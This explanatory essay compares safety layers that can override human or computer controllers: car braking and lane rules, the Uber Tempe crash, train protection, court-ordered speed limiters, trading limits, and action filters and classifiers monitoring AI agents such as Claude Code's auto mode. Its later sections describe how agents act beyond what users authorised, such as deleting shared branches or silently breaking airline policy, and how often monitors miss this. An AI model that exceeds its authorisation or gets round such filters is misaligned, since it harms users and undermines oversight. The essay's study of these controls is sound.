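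Drivers can nearly always override lane keeping and speed assistance. European rules cap the force needed to overcome lane keeping at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. For speed assistance, carmakers can choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a cut in engine power, but a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator must be able to exceed the speed limit.

Emergency braking is harder to get right, because a driver close to an obstacle may be about to steer round it. The car from the earlier examples needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A swerve that moves it 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres, so a driver who plans to swerve is still safe between 25 and 18 metres from the obstacle. If the layer waits until the car can neither stop nor swerve in time, it never interrupts a good swerve, but a car whose driver doesn't swerve hits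 the obstacle at about 11 m/s. Below about 14 m/s, stopping takes less room than swerving, so the layer can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car in time.

The UN regulation on emergency braking, which the EU applies, lets the driver interrupt the braking with any action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or switching on an indicator. Pedal-error control instead treats the same full press as a probable mistake. In its tests under UN Regulation 175, a stationary car faces an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres away and someone floors the accelerator. The car must either stop short or hit the obstacle at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have without the system.

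Both rules are based on sensible guesses about people, who confuse the pedals when parking and sometimes accelerate to escape danger. Neither guess applies to a computer. A learned policy can't step on the wrong pedal, and a full-throttle command from it is not evidence that it has noticed the obstacle.

### Crashes prevented, and systems switched off

Stability control has the best record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimates that stability control roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. The best figures for emergency braking come from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government. In 2025 it reported that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 52% on cars from model years 2021 to 2023, up from 46% on those from 2015 to 2017. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists cut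 frontal crashes with them by only 9%.

The evidence on lane keeping is weaker. In *The Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Sternlund, Strandroth and colleagues (2017) studied Volvos in Sweden that had either a warning or automatic steering. They estimated 53% fewer head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes on faster roads free of ice and snow, but the data were also consistent with a reduction as small as 11%. Toyota reported in 2016 that its pedal-error control cut pedal-error accidents in car parks by about 70%. All these figures come from real crashes, so they include the effect of any extra risks drivers take because they feel protected.

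A system can only prevent crashes while it is on. IIHS researchers checked 983 cars brought to dealers for servicing and found emergency braking or collision warning on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane systems on in only 51%. A lane system can give several false alarms in one journey, whereas emergency braking, like Auto GCAS, hardly ever acts. In an IIHS study published in 2024, lane systems were on in nearly nine cars out of ten. The use of gentler steering corrections instead of beeps may explain part of the increase, though a sample of cars at dealers can't prove it.

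Who uses speed assistance matters more than how often it is used on average. For *Would Those Who Need ISA, Use It?* (2006), Samantha Jamson let people in a driving simulator choose when to turn on a speed limiter, a form of intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The drivers who liked to speed used it least. The European rule lets any driver override the limit by pressing the accelerator, so it gives the least protection against habitual speeders.

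### The American standard for emergency braking

The US rule is stricter than Europe's in some ways, but no carmaker has to meet it yet. As Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), new cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. They will also have to brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries. The rule also bars carmakers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

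To avoid a crash at 62 mph, the layer has to start braking while the driver could still swerve, so it will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to swerve. An industry association called the rule disastrous and said it would endlessly frustrate drivers. In January 2025 the association asked a court to review the rule, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal isn't final, because the public has 60 days from publication to comment, although the headline *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that it is. The agency says 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. It has also asked for data on false braking, which would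 show how often the stricter rule makes the safety layer brake unnecessarily.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "particularly confounding" when the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The government has also proposed letting highly automated cars do without brake pedals, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Passengers in a car without pedals could not press one to overrule the safety layer, so any such right would have to go to the computer or to nobody.

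### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with City Safety, Volvo's factory-installed system of collision warnings and emergency braking. City Safety was on when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever the computer took over.

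The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. The classification changed several times, and each time the software discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

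With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases without braking, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when the wait began. Uber was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Los Angeles Times (2018) quotes the preliminary report's reason, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Hard braking couldn't prevent this one, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

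In those last moments, the limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the one-second wait, which has attracted most of the criticism. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 m/s², but braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

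For all this, Uber relied on the operator as the fallback. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also noted that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation, and worse when the automation seldom fails. Like the airliner autopilots that disconnect in uncertain situations, Uber's design was safe only if someone was ready to take over.

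### What Volvo's brakes might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Nobody knew Herzberg's exact movements, so Volvo's engineers tried 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. In the simulation, City Safety detected her 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking with 1.4 seconds to go. Even if the driver did not react, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 cases because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

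These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly on a road at night. The pedestrian function was meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have begun. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, provided some independent support when it repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Even if City Safety had only slowed the car that much, Herzberg would have had a much better chance of surviving.

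Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In Uber's own test, then, a better controller would have prevented the crash without any help from Volvo. But nobody can rely on a controller that is still under development, and Uber had removed the independent check during that stage.

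### What it would have taken to share the layer

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for switching City Safety off. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to choose between two sources of braking commands. In Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), Uber officials gave a simpler explanation, that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

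Neither reason concerns how well the computer drove. The mathematics of the safe set holds for any controller, but City Safety also depended on reliable radar signals and a brake module with a rule for conflicts, and a human driver had never interfered with either.

A shared layer would also have had to settle how to interpret steering, which the NTSB didn't discuss. City Safety braked if the driver failed to respond to a danger by braking or steering away, so it treated steering as a sign that the driver was alert. About 1.5 seconds before the crash, Uber's software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as unknown. If it had started to turn the wheel, City Safety might have registered this as a driver's response and not braked. Checking whether the steering will clear the obstacle would be safer. That test also works for a human driver, although it would sometimes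 trigger braking when the driver was about to turn the wheel further.

Uber and Volvo solved the two engineering problems within nine months. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, and City Safety stayed on whether a person or the computer was driving. If both systems called for emergency braking, a new rule gave one priority, depending on the circumstances. Uber also dropped the one-second wait and reported no rise in false hard braking. However, the test was easier because the cars now drove no faster than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

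### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota planned Guardian from the start to work with both human drivers and self-driving systems. In a 2019 speech that Toyota published, Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, called it "a redundant check" on self-driving systems and compared it to the flight controls of a fighter jet. Near the limits of safe driving, Guardian would nudge the driver back by blending its commands with the driver's, without a sudden switch in control.

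Guardian could do more than brake. Toyota's engineers recorded a three-car crash on a Californian motorway and re-created it on a test track, where Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. Having more ways to avoid a crash widens the safe set, but makes the layer much more complicated than City Safety. Pratt's evidence came from simulations and closed tracks, where the engineers could choose the scenarios.

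Using Guardian with both human and AI controllers raises two difficulties. First, MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* reports that an early version used cameras to follow the driver's head and gaze and estimate whether the driver had noticed a hazard. This test is identity-aware, like the proposal to help an unconscious fighter pilot sooner than an alert one. Second, Guardian takes over from an unaware driver and then offers control back, as John Leonard of MIT and the institute later described in MIT Mechanical Engineering's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*. A self-driving system has no gaze to follow, so Guardian would need some other sign that the system was ready to drive again.

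The second difficulty arises when Guardian checks Chauffeur, Toyota's own self-driving system. Toyota Research Institute (2017) said that the two systems' perception and planning software was "basically the same". If Chauffeur failed to recognise someone pushing a bicycle, Guardian might well fail too. Like other layers that share equipment with the controller, Guardian would be a better check on a person or another company's software than on Chauffeur.

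Toyota planned to make Guardian standard on the e-Palette, an electric vehicle for transport services. It began selling the e-Palette in September 2025 (Toyota, 2025), but it isn't clear whether the production vehicle has Guardian.

### Train protection

Railways already have a layer like the one Toyota described. The European Train Control System (ETCS) sets how far a train may go and how fast. A computer on board uses the train's speed, its brakes and the slope of the track to calculate the braking needed to stay within both limits. Where the speed limit is 100 km/h, the driver gets a warning above 104. The computer applies the ordinary brakes above 105.5 and the emergency brakes above 107.5. The driver can't release the ordinary brakes until the train is back within the limit, so there is no equivalent of flooring a car's accelerator to override the braking.

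Some trains now drive themselves between stations under ETCS, with a driver in the cab to watch the line. London's Thameslink began doing this with passengers in 2018. The European specifications have since added a mode for automatic driving, in which a computer controls the motors and brakes while ETCS supervises it. If the train runs too fast, ETCS applies the emergency brake, whether a person or a computer is driving.

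Dividing authority is much easier on rails than on roads. A train can't swerve, so braking is nearly always the right fallback, and the signalling keeps other trains far enough behind that a sudden stop is safe. A train can also resolve the conflict that Volvo's brake module couldn't, by applying the stronger braking command. On a road, that rule could cause a crash if the car behind is close, and it would prevent Guardian from accelerating out of danger. ETCS also doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, because it gets its limits from the railway.

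Even so, ETCS makes an allowance for human reaction time. As a train approaches a stopping point, the permitted speed shown to the driver falls early enough to give the driver 4 seconds to react before the computer brakes. At 160 km/h, a train covers about 178 metres in that time. An automatic driver reacts much faster and could in principle brake later, which would help a busy line carry more trains. The 4 seconds resemble the 1.5 seconds in Auto GCAS, but they mainly affect what the driver sees, while the emergency limit comes from the physics of the train.

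ETCS also gives the driver a limited right to override. If a signal fails, the driver can get permission from the signaller to pass the end of the authorised section, press an override button and continue slowly, by default at no more than 40 km/h. This depends on the driver talking to someone who knows the line is clear. With a driver on board, the railway can leave that decision to a person and doesn't have to give the computer the same right.

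### Speed limiters for particular drivers

All the car systems so far treat human drivers much the same. On 1 July 2026 Virginia became the first US state to put into effect a programme that treats them differently. Under the rules in Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, a court can order people convicted of racing or certain kinds of reckless driving to fit a speed limiter, in many cases instead of suspending their licence. Drivers with too many penalty points can choose nine months with the device instead of a 90-day suspension.

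The speed limiter looks up the local speed limit by GPS and stops the car from accelerating past it. In a demonstration reported in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 on another. Drivers in Europe can override their speed assistance by pressing the accelerator, but drivers with the limiter can exceed the limit only by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car (Hurd, 2026, *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*). Each use gains 67 metres on a vehicle travelling at the limit, which is enough to overtake one lorry but not several in a row.

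As filed, the Florida Legislature's *HB 557* (2026) would have allowed more, up to a minute at up to 10 mph over the limit, which gains four times the distance. Determining which allowance is right requires estimating how often an offender would need it and how often they would abuse it.

About 100 Virginia drivers had the speed-limiting device by early November. Some complained that it placed them on the wrong road, so it might apply a neighboring street's 35 mph limit on a 65 mph motorway. The device can't brake, so the car would slow down gradually, but a car that can't get back up to speed in fast traffic is a hazard. Anyone who disconnects the device risks up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025). One offender has already been caught tampering with the device.

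Other places are following. Illinois will require a limiter after two offences in a year, as Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*, and Arizona's law takes effect in July 2027. New York City has a programme for repeat speeders, but as of late October it had no start date, according to Sussman (2026) in *DOT Still Doesn't Know When It Will Launch the 'Stop Super Speeder'*. The city is also fitting more limiters to the cars it owns, as Kuntzman (2026) reports in *Mamdani Administration To Add More Speed Control Devices Inside City-Owned Cars*. Those limiters apply to any employee who drives the cars, with or without a record of speeding.

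Virginia's limiter is aimed at a person, but it cannot identify the driver. The court identifies the offender, and the law then requires the device in every car the offender owns or co-owns. If the offender shares a car with her husband, he gets the same limit when he drives it, even with a clean record, and so would a self-driving system. If she borrows a friend's car, only the terms of her restricted licence constrain her. The state could have the device recognise drivers by a personal key, which would exempt the husband, but his wife could then borrow his key.

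## How do filters on AI agents' actions treat the agent and its user?

Virginia's speed limiter can't distinguish an offender from her husband. Computer systems usually distinguish people by their logins, but an AI agent often works under its user's login. Such an agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that read files, run commands, send emails or move money. An action filter is a safety layer that checks these calls before they run. Many filters check only the agent's calls, and some accept the user's instructions as permission for a call they would otherwise block.

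### One payment through an action filter

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to pay a plumber's two invoices, for $300 and $250, and a filter limits payments to any one recipient to $500 a day. When the assistant proposes the first transfer, the filter holds it and calculates the new daily total. The total would be $300, so the filter lets the transfer through. The second transfer would bring the total to $550, so the filter blocks it, leaves the recorded total at $300 and sends the assistant the reason. The assistant can then look for another way to finish the job. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "intercept-evaluate-commit cycle".

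Some filters prompt a person instead. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents. Its filter allows each call, denies it or prompts a person to decide. The filter applies fixed safety checks before the user's own rules, so a user who has allowed a whole class of commands for convenience can't accidentally let through the most dangerous ones.

Like aircraft, action filters can have hard and soft limits. *RATION* (2026) describes a filter that blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. If the agent is only doing more of something than expected, the filter holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so an agent first stopped at 20 emails would next be stopped at 30 and then at 45. This lets the AI agent exceed a soft limit, as a Boeing 777 pilot can.

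A filter could also repair the payment by reducing it to $200, the most it could let the assistant send. This is the nearest safe action, in the sense used for cars and aircraft. A driver hardly notices slightly firmer braking, but a $200 payment leaves $50 of the plumber's $250 invoice unpaid. Many computer commands, such as deleting a database, have no similar action that would be both safe and useful. This may be one reason repair is rare in commercial products. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reviews published descriptions of these products and finds that an action either proceeds or raises an alert and waits for a person.

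### Every access by every subject

In computer security, this kind of check is called a reference monitor. James Anderson described it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force as a component that checks attempts to use files, devices and other resources. It has to check every attempt (the same no-bypass rule), resist tampering and be small enough for engineers to verify.

A reference monitor checks every user or program that requests access. People and software go through the same procedure, but the decision usually depends on who is asking. If Alice may delete a file and Bob may not, the monitor allows the command from Alice and blocks it from Bob. The car's braking calculation didn't include the driver's identity because the danger of hitting a wall is the same whoever is driving, whereas deleting a file can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether its owner wanted it gone.

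### Trading limits for people and algorithms

Stock markets have a digital safety layer that comes closer to ignoring who is in control. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange and stop any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives both computer malfunction and human error as reasons for the rule.

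The SEC's staff later confirmed that this applies to all orders, "whether entered manually by a trader or generated automatically by a computer". The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows manual checks when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. But if any electronic system helps execute the trade, the checks must be automated. The exception depends on how an order reaches the market, so an order that a person types into a computer gets the same automated checks as one generated by an algorithm.

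Brokers must set a credit threshold for each customer, so a large pension fund can have a higher limit than a small investor, whether a trader or an algorithm places its orders.

Both algorithms and people have exposed weak limits. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had not linked the account receiving the trades to automated limits on the firm's total exposure.

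In the human case, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022, but typed the figure into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British regulator, reports that a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion, and later controls blocked or suspended most of the rest. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and it lost $48 million.

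The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 alerts, which leaves 646 soft ones. A soft limit works only if someone reads the warning. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, faulted Citigroup for having no hard limit on the value of a whole basket of shares, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. Such a limit would have stopped this order whether a person or a program had sent it.

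American futures regulators considered rules specifically for algorithms but decided against them. In 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) withdrew a controversial proposal aimed at automated trading, as Mondaq's *CFTC Considers New Approach to Regulation of Electronic Trading* reports. The replacement requires exchanges to apply risk controls to electronic orders in general. When the CFTC proposed it, the dangers it listed included malfunctioning systems and "fat finger" mistakes by people.

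Trading limits can apply to everyone because they mainly protect the broker and the market. A $444 billion order threatens both even if the trader intended it. But many of the harms an AI agent can do consist of doing something the user didn't want.

### Fixed rules on tool calls

The simplest action filters use fixed rules that a program can check exactly. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four such rules on AI agents handling simulated airline bookings. One rule blocked cancellations that the airline's policy didn't allow. The others covered baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read.

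The airline's tools carried out any correctly formatted command, even if it broke the airline's policy. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, get no error message and report success. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, 78% of failures were silent like this. Adding the rules raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

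Of the four rules, one was right all 161 times it blocked a call and produced nearly all the improvement, while another was right only 5% of the time. Even on tasks where a rule blocked something, GPT-4o mini succeeded only 33% of the time, up from 14%, since it still had to work out the right action after a rule blocked a wrong one.

Reddy and colleagues found little benefit in a simulated shop, where the tools already blocked forbidden orders. A tool that enforces its own policy protects the business from anyone or anything that uses it, including a tired employee. The airline's tools depended on their users to follow the policy. Building the rules into the tools would treat people and agents alike, which would suit any rule the airline wants everyone to follow.

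Designers also have to decide what happens if the filter fails. Reddy and colleagues' filter lets the call through, so a broken rule can't stop the agent from working. The system in *LEANGUARD* (2026), whose developers verified its rules with computer-checked proofs, blocks the call instead. In its tests, faults in the connecting software caused 72 of the 1,702 blocks. As with Auto GCAS, letting the action through makes most sense when an alert person is watching.

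Many safety rules are hard to turn into exact checks. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security instructions developers wrote for the coding agent Claude Code with its built-in permission controls. The controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions by an automated count, and checks by human readers suggest the true share is lower. Enforcing "Never commit secrets", for instance, requires checking what a file contains, while the controls match things like commands and file paths.

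### Rules for a single request

A fixed rule also doesn't account for which task the agent is supposed to be doing. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider an assistant with a tool for sending money. The assistant needs the tool if the user asks it to refund someone who paid them last week, but sending money would be theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A rule written in advance has to allow both payments or forbid both.

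Their system, developed mainly at Google, writes new rules for each request. Before the agent starts work, a separate language model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. For the refund, the rules might require the agent to list recent transactions first, then let it send money only to someone on that list and only in the amount received. Because the model that writes the rules doesn't read emails or web pages, an attacker can't change the rules by planting instructions there, a common way of hijacking agents called prompt injection.

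Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker completely controls the agent, and checked whether the filter's rules left any way to carry out the attack. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks in one set of test tasks and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. On the longer tasks, that was about twice as many as a list of permitted tools could. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the filter as without it.

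Sapien compares an agent's actions with the user's request, and it explicitly does not check the request itself for mistakes. If a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the filter allows the deletion because it is within the request. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation step for risky actions. Sapien's test can't treat human and AI controllers the same way, because there would be no request to compare the user's own actions with.

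### Filters that predict consequences

A tool call can obey every rule and still lead to trouble several steps later. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to predict such consequences and suggest a safer action. They took the idea from safety filters for robots and vehicles, but their filter works with text.

Suppose a user has $1,000 in the bank and wants to keep at least $800 for living costs. A shopping agent proposes buying a $150 printer. That leaves a margin of $50, so a filter that checked only the immediate result would allow it. But if the printer comes with an ink subscription that will take another $100 this month and that the user can't cancel, the margin will fall to −$50. The filter estimates

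Q(z, a) = the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a now and the safest available choices follow

Here z is the situation as the agent reconstructs it from the text it has received. If Q is above zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes an action from its fallback policy, such as choosing a cheaper printer without a subscription. Oh and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for their racing car, with distance instead of money.

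The filter learns by trial and error in a simulation, from what happens after each action. Pandya and colleagues tested it in simulated driving, online shopping and giving advice to a driver. It detected danger more reliably than filters trained on labelled text, without hurting the agents' performance. Replacing an action also balanced safety and task success better than blocking it. Unlike the braking formula, the filter has to learn how the world responds, so the proof for any controller holds only if the filter has learned this correctly.

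The filter is described as model-agnostic, meaning that the same one can protect different language models without access to their internal workings or training data. This is weaker than controller-agnostic, which would also cover people. In the driver-advice test, the driver is part of the world that the filter tries to predict. The AI might suggest steering left, the filter might change the suggestion, and the driver then decides what to do. If the driver swerves without asking for advice, the filter does nothing.

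The formula also allows the filter to check a person's actions, but the filter would need to intercept those actions and be trained on situations that people get into. For example, a person might make a purchase knowing that a salary payment is due tomorrow. If the agent has never read about that payment, the filter would overestimate the danger of the purchase.

### What a filter can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a filter can enforce when it must decide before an action runs and can't undo it afterwards. A perfect filter would never allow a violation and never interfere with a controller that is obeying the policy. Ray proves that such a filter is possible only if every violation happens at a definite point in the sequence of actions and the filter can track enough history to recognise that point.

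The plumber's payment limit qualifies because the filter only needs a running total for each recipient and day. A rule that nothing may be sent after the user withdraws the assistant's access also qualifies. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment doesn't, because the filter has to allow or block the payment before it can detect whether a confirmation follows. If it blocks the payment, it may be stopping an assistant that would have obeyed the rule, but if it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't get the money back.

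This result holds for any sequence of proposals, whether a person or an AI sends them. It assumes that the filter has the facts it needs. If the $500 limit should cover the whole account, but the filter receives only the agent's transfers, the user could send the plumber $400 by hand and the agent could send another $400. To enforce the limit, the filter has to count the user's payments too, or the agent needs a separate budget.

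In Ray's model, blocking an action is always safe, because an unsent email can't break a rule about sending emails. This assumption suits email better than driving. Pandya and colleagues point out that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Even an office assistant can do harm by not paying the rent on time, although a rule that only forbids certain payments wouldn't count this as a violation.

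Other policies need judgement. To stop an assistant from emailing personal data to strangers, a filter has to decide whether a message contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that for any given rate of missed violations, there is a lowest rate of false blocks that any rule can achieve with the information available. Better information may lower that rate.

These error rates can also change once the filter is running, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray shows that records of an agent working without a filter may therefore not reveal how well the agent and the filter will work together. A person might react to a block differently from an agent, so a filter could have different error rates for people and agents even if it applies the same rules to both.

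### Claude Code's auto mode

The clearest case of unequal treatment is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve most commands and file changes. In auto mode, another AI model, called the classifier, takes over most of these approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

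Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks most of the commands Claude proposes. Reading files and editing them inside the project skip this check because they are harmless or easy to reverse. For other commands, the classifier usually makes a quick yes-or-no decision first, leaning towards blocking. If it flags a command, it checks it again with more careful reasoning. When a command is blocked, Claude receives an explanation and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

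Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results of tool calls because they might contain planted instructions. The user's messages are kept because they count as authorisation. Anything Claude decides on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. Claude listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

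The same action can therefore get three different responses, depending on how it reaches the computer.

| Action | Claude decides to do it | The user explicitly tells Claude to do it | The user types the command themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Delete branches on a shared server | Blocked | May run | Auto mode does not check it |
| Send secret data outside the organisation | Blocked | Blocked | Auto mode does not check it |

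The last row is a hard limit on the agent that doesn't apply to its user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that anyone who wants to run such a command must leave auto mode or run it personally. This ensures that a person has deliberately chosen to send the secret and leaves no doubt about who did, though the secret is just as exposed as if the agent had sent it.

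Anthropic also tried a classifier that received only Claude's commands. This was closer to a controller-agnostic filter, because it had no information about what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce these false interventions.

Judging authorisation was also the classifier's weak point. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

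Another AI can fill the role of user. When Claude hands part of a task to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instructions as if they came from a user, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when Claude delegates the work, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the human user asked for. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again before Claude receives the results.

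### Human reviewers against the classifier

Anthropic argues for replacing human approval on the grounds that people hardly ever withhold it. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the work as a whole.

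To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. At some point, each tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

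The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so inattentive approval added very little as a second check on the classifier.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with a real database at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The classifier still misses some dangerous actions, and how many depends on the test.

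| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted | 17% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most worrying figure because it was measured on real mistakes by Claude. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The figure comes from Anthropic's earlier account, and the classifier has improved since. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents used by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real mistakes but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which is the trade-off Ray describes.

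Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

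All these results compare reviewers of an AI's commands, rather than comparing commands from an AI with commands from a person. A developer who approves Claude's mistakes out of habit may be much more careful when typing a command, or may also make plenty of mistakes. To find out, someone could run the classifier on commands that developers type themselves and count how many of the flagged commands the developers later regret. The classifier would need another way to assess authorisation, since typing a command already shows that the user wanted to run it, but it could still check whether the user understood what the command would do.

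### Should an agent share its user's permissions?

A filter allows or blocks an agent's actions, but the computer's permissions determine what the agent could do without a filter. Many agents use their owner's login. Fisher and Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue against this in *Back to the Future*. They want each agent to have its own identity and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system running it.

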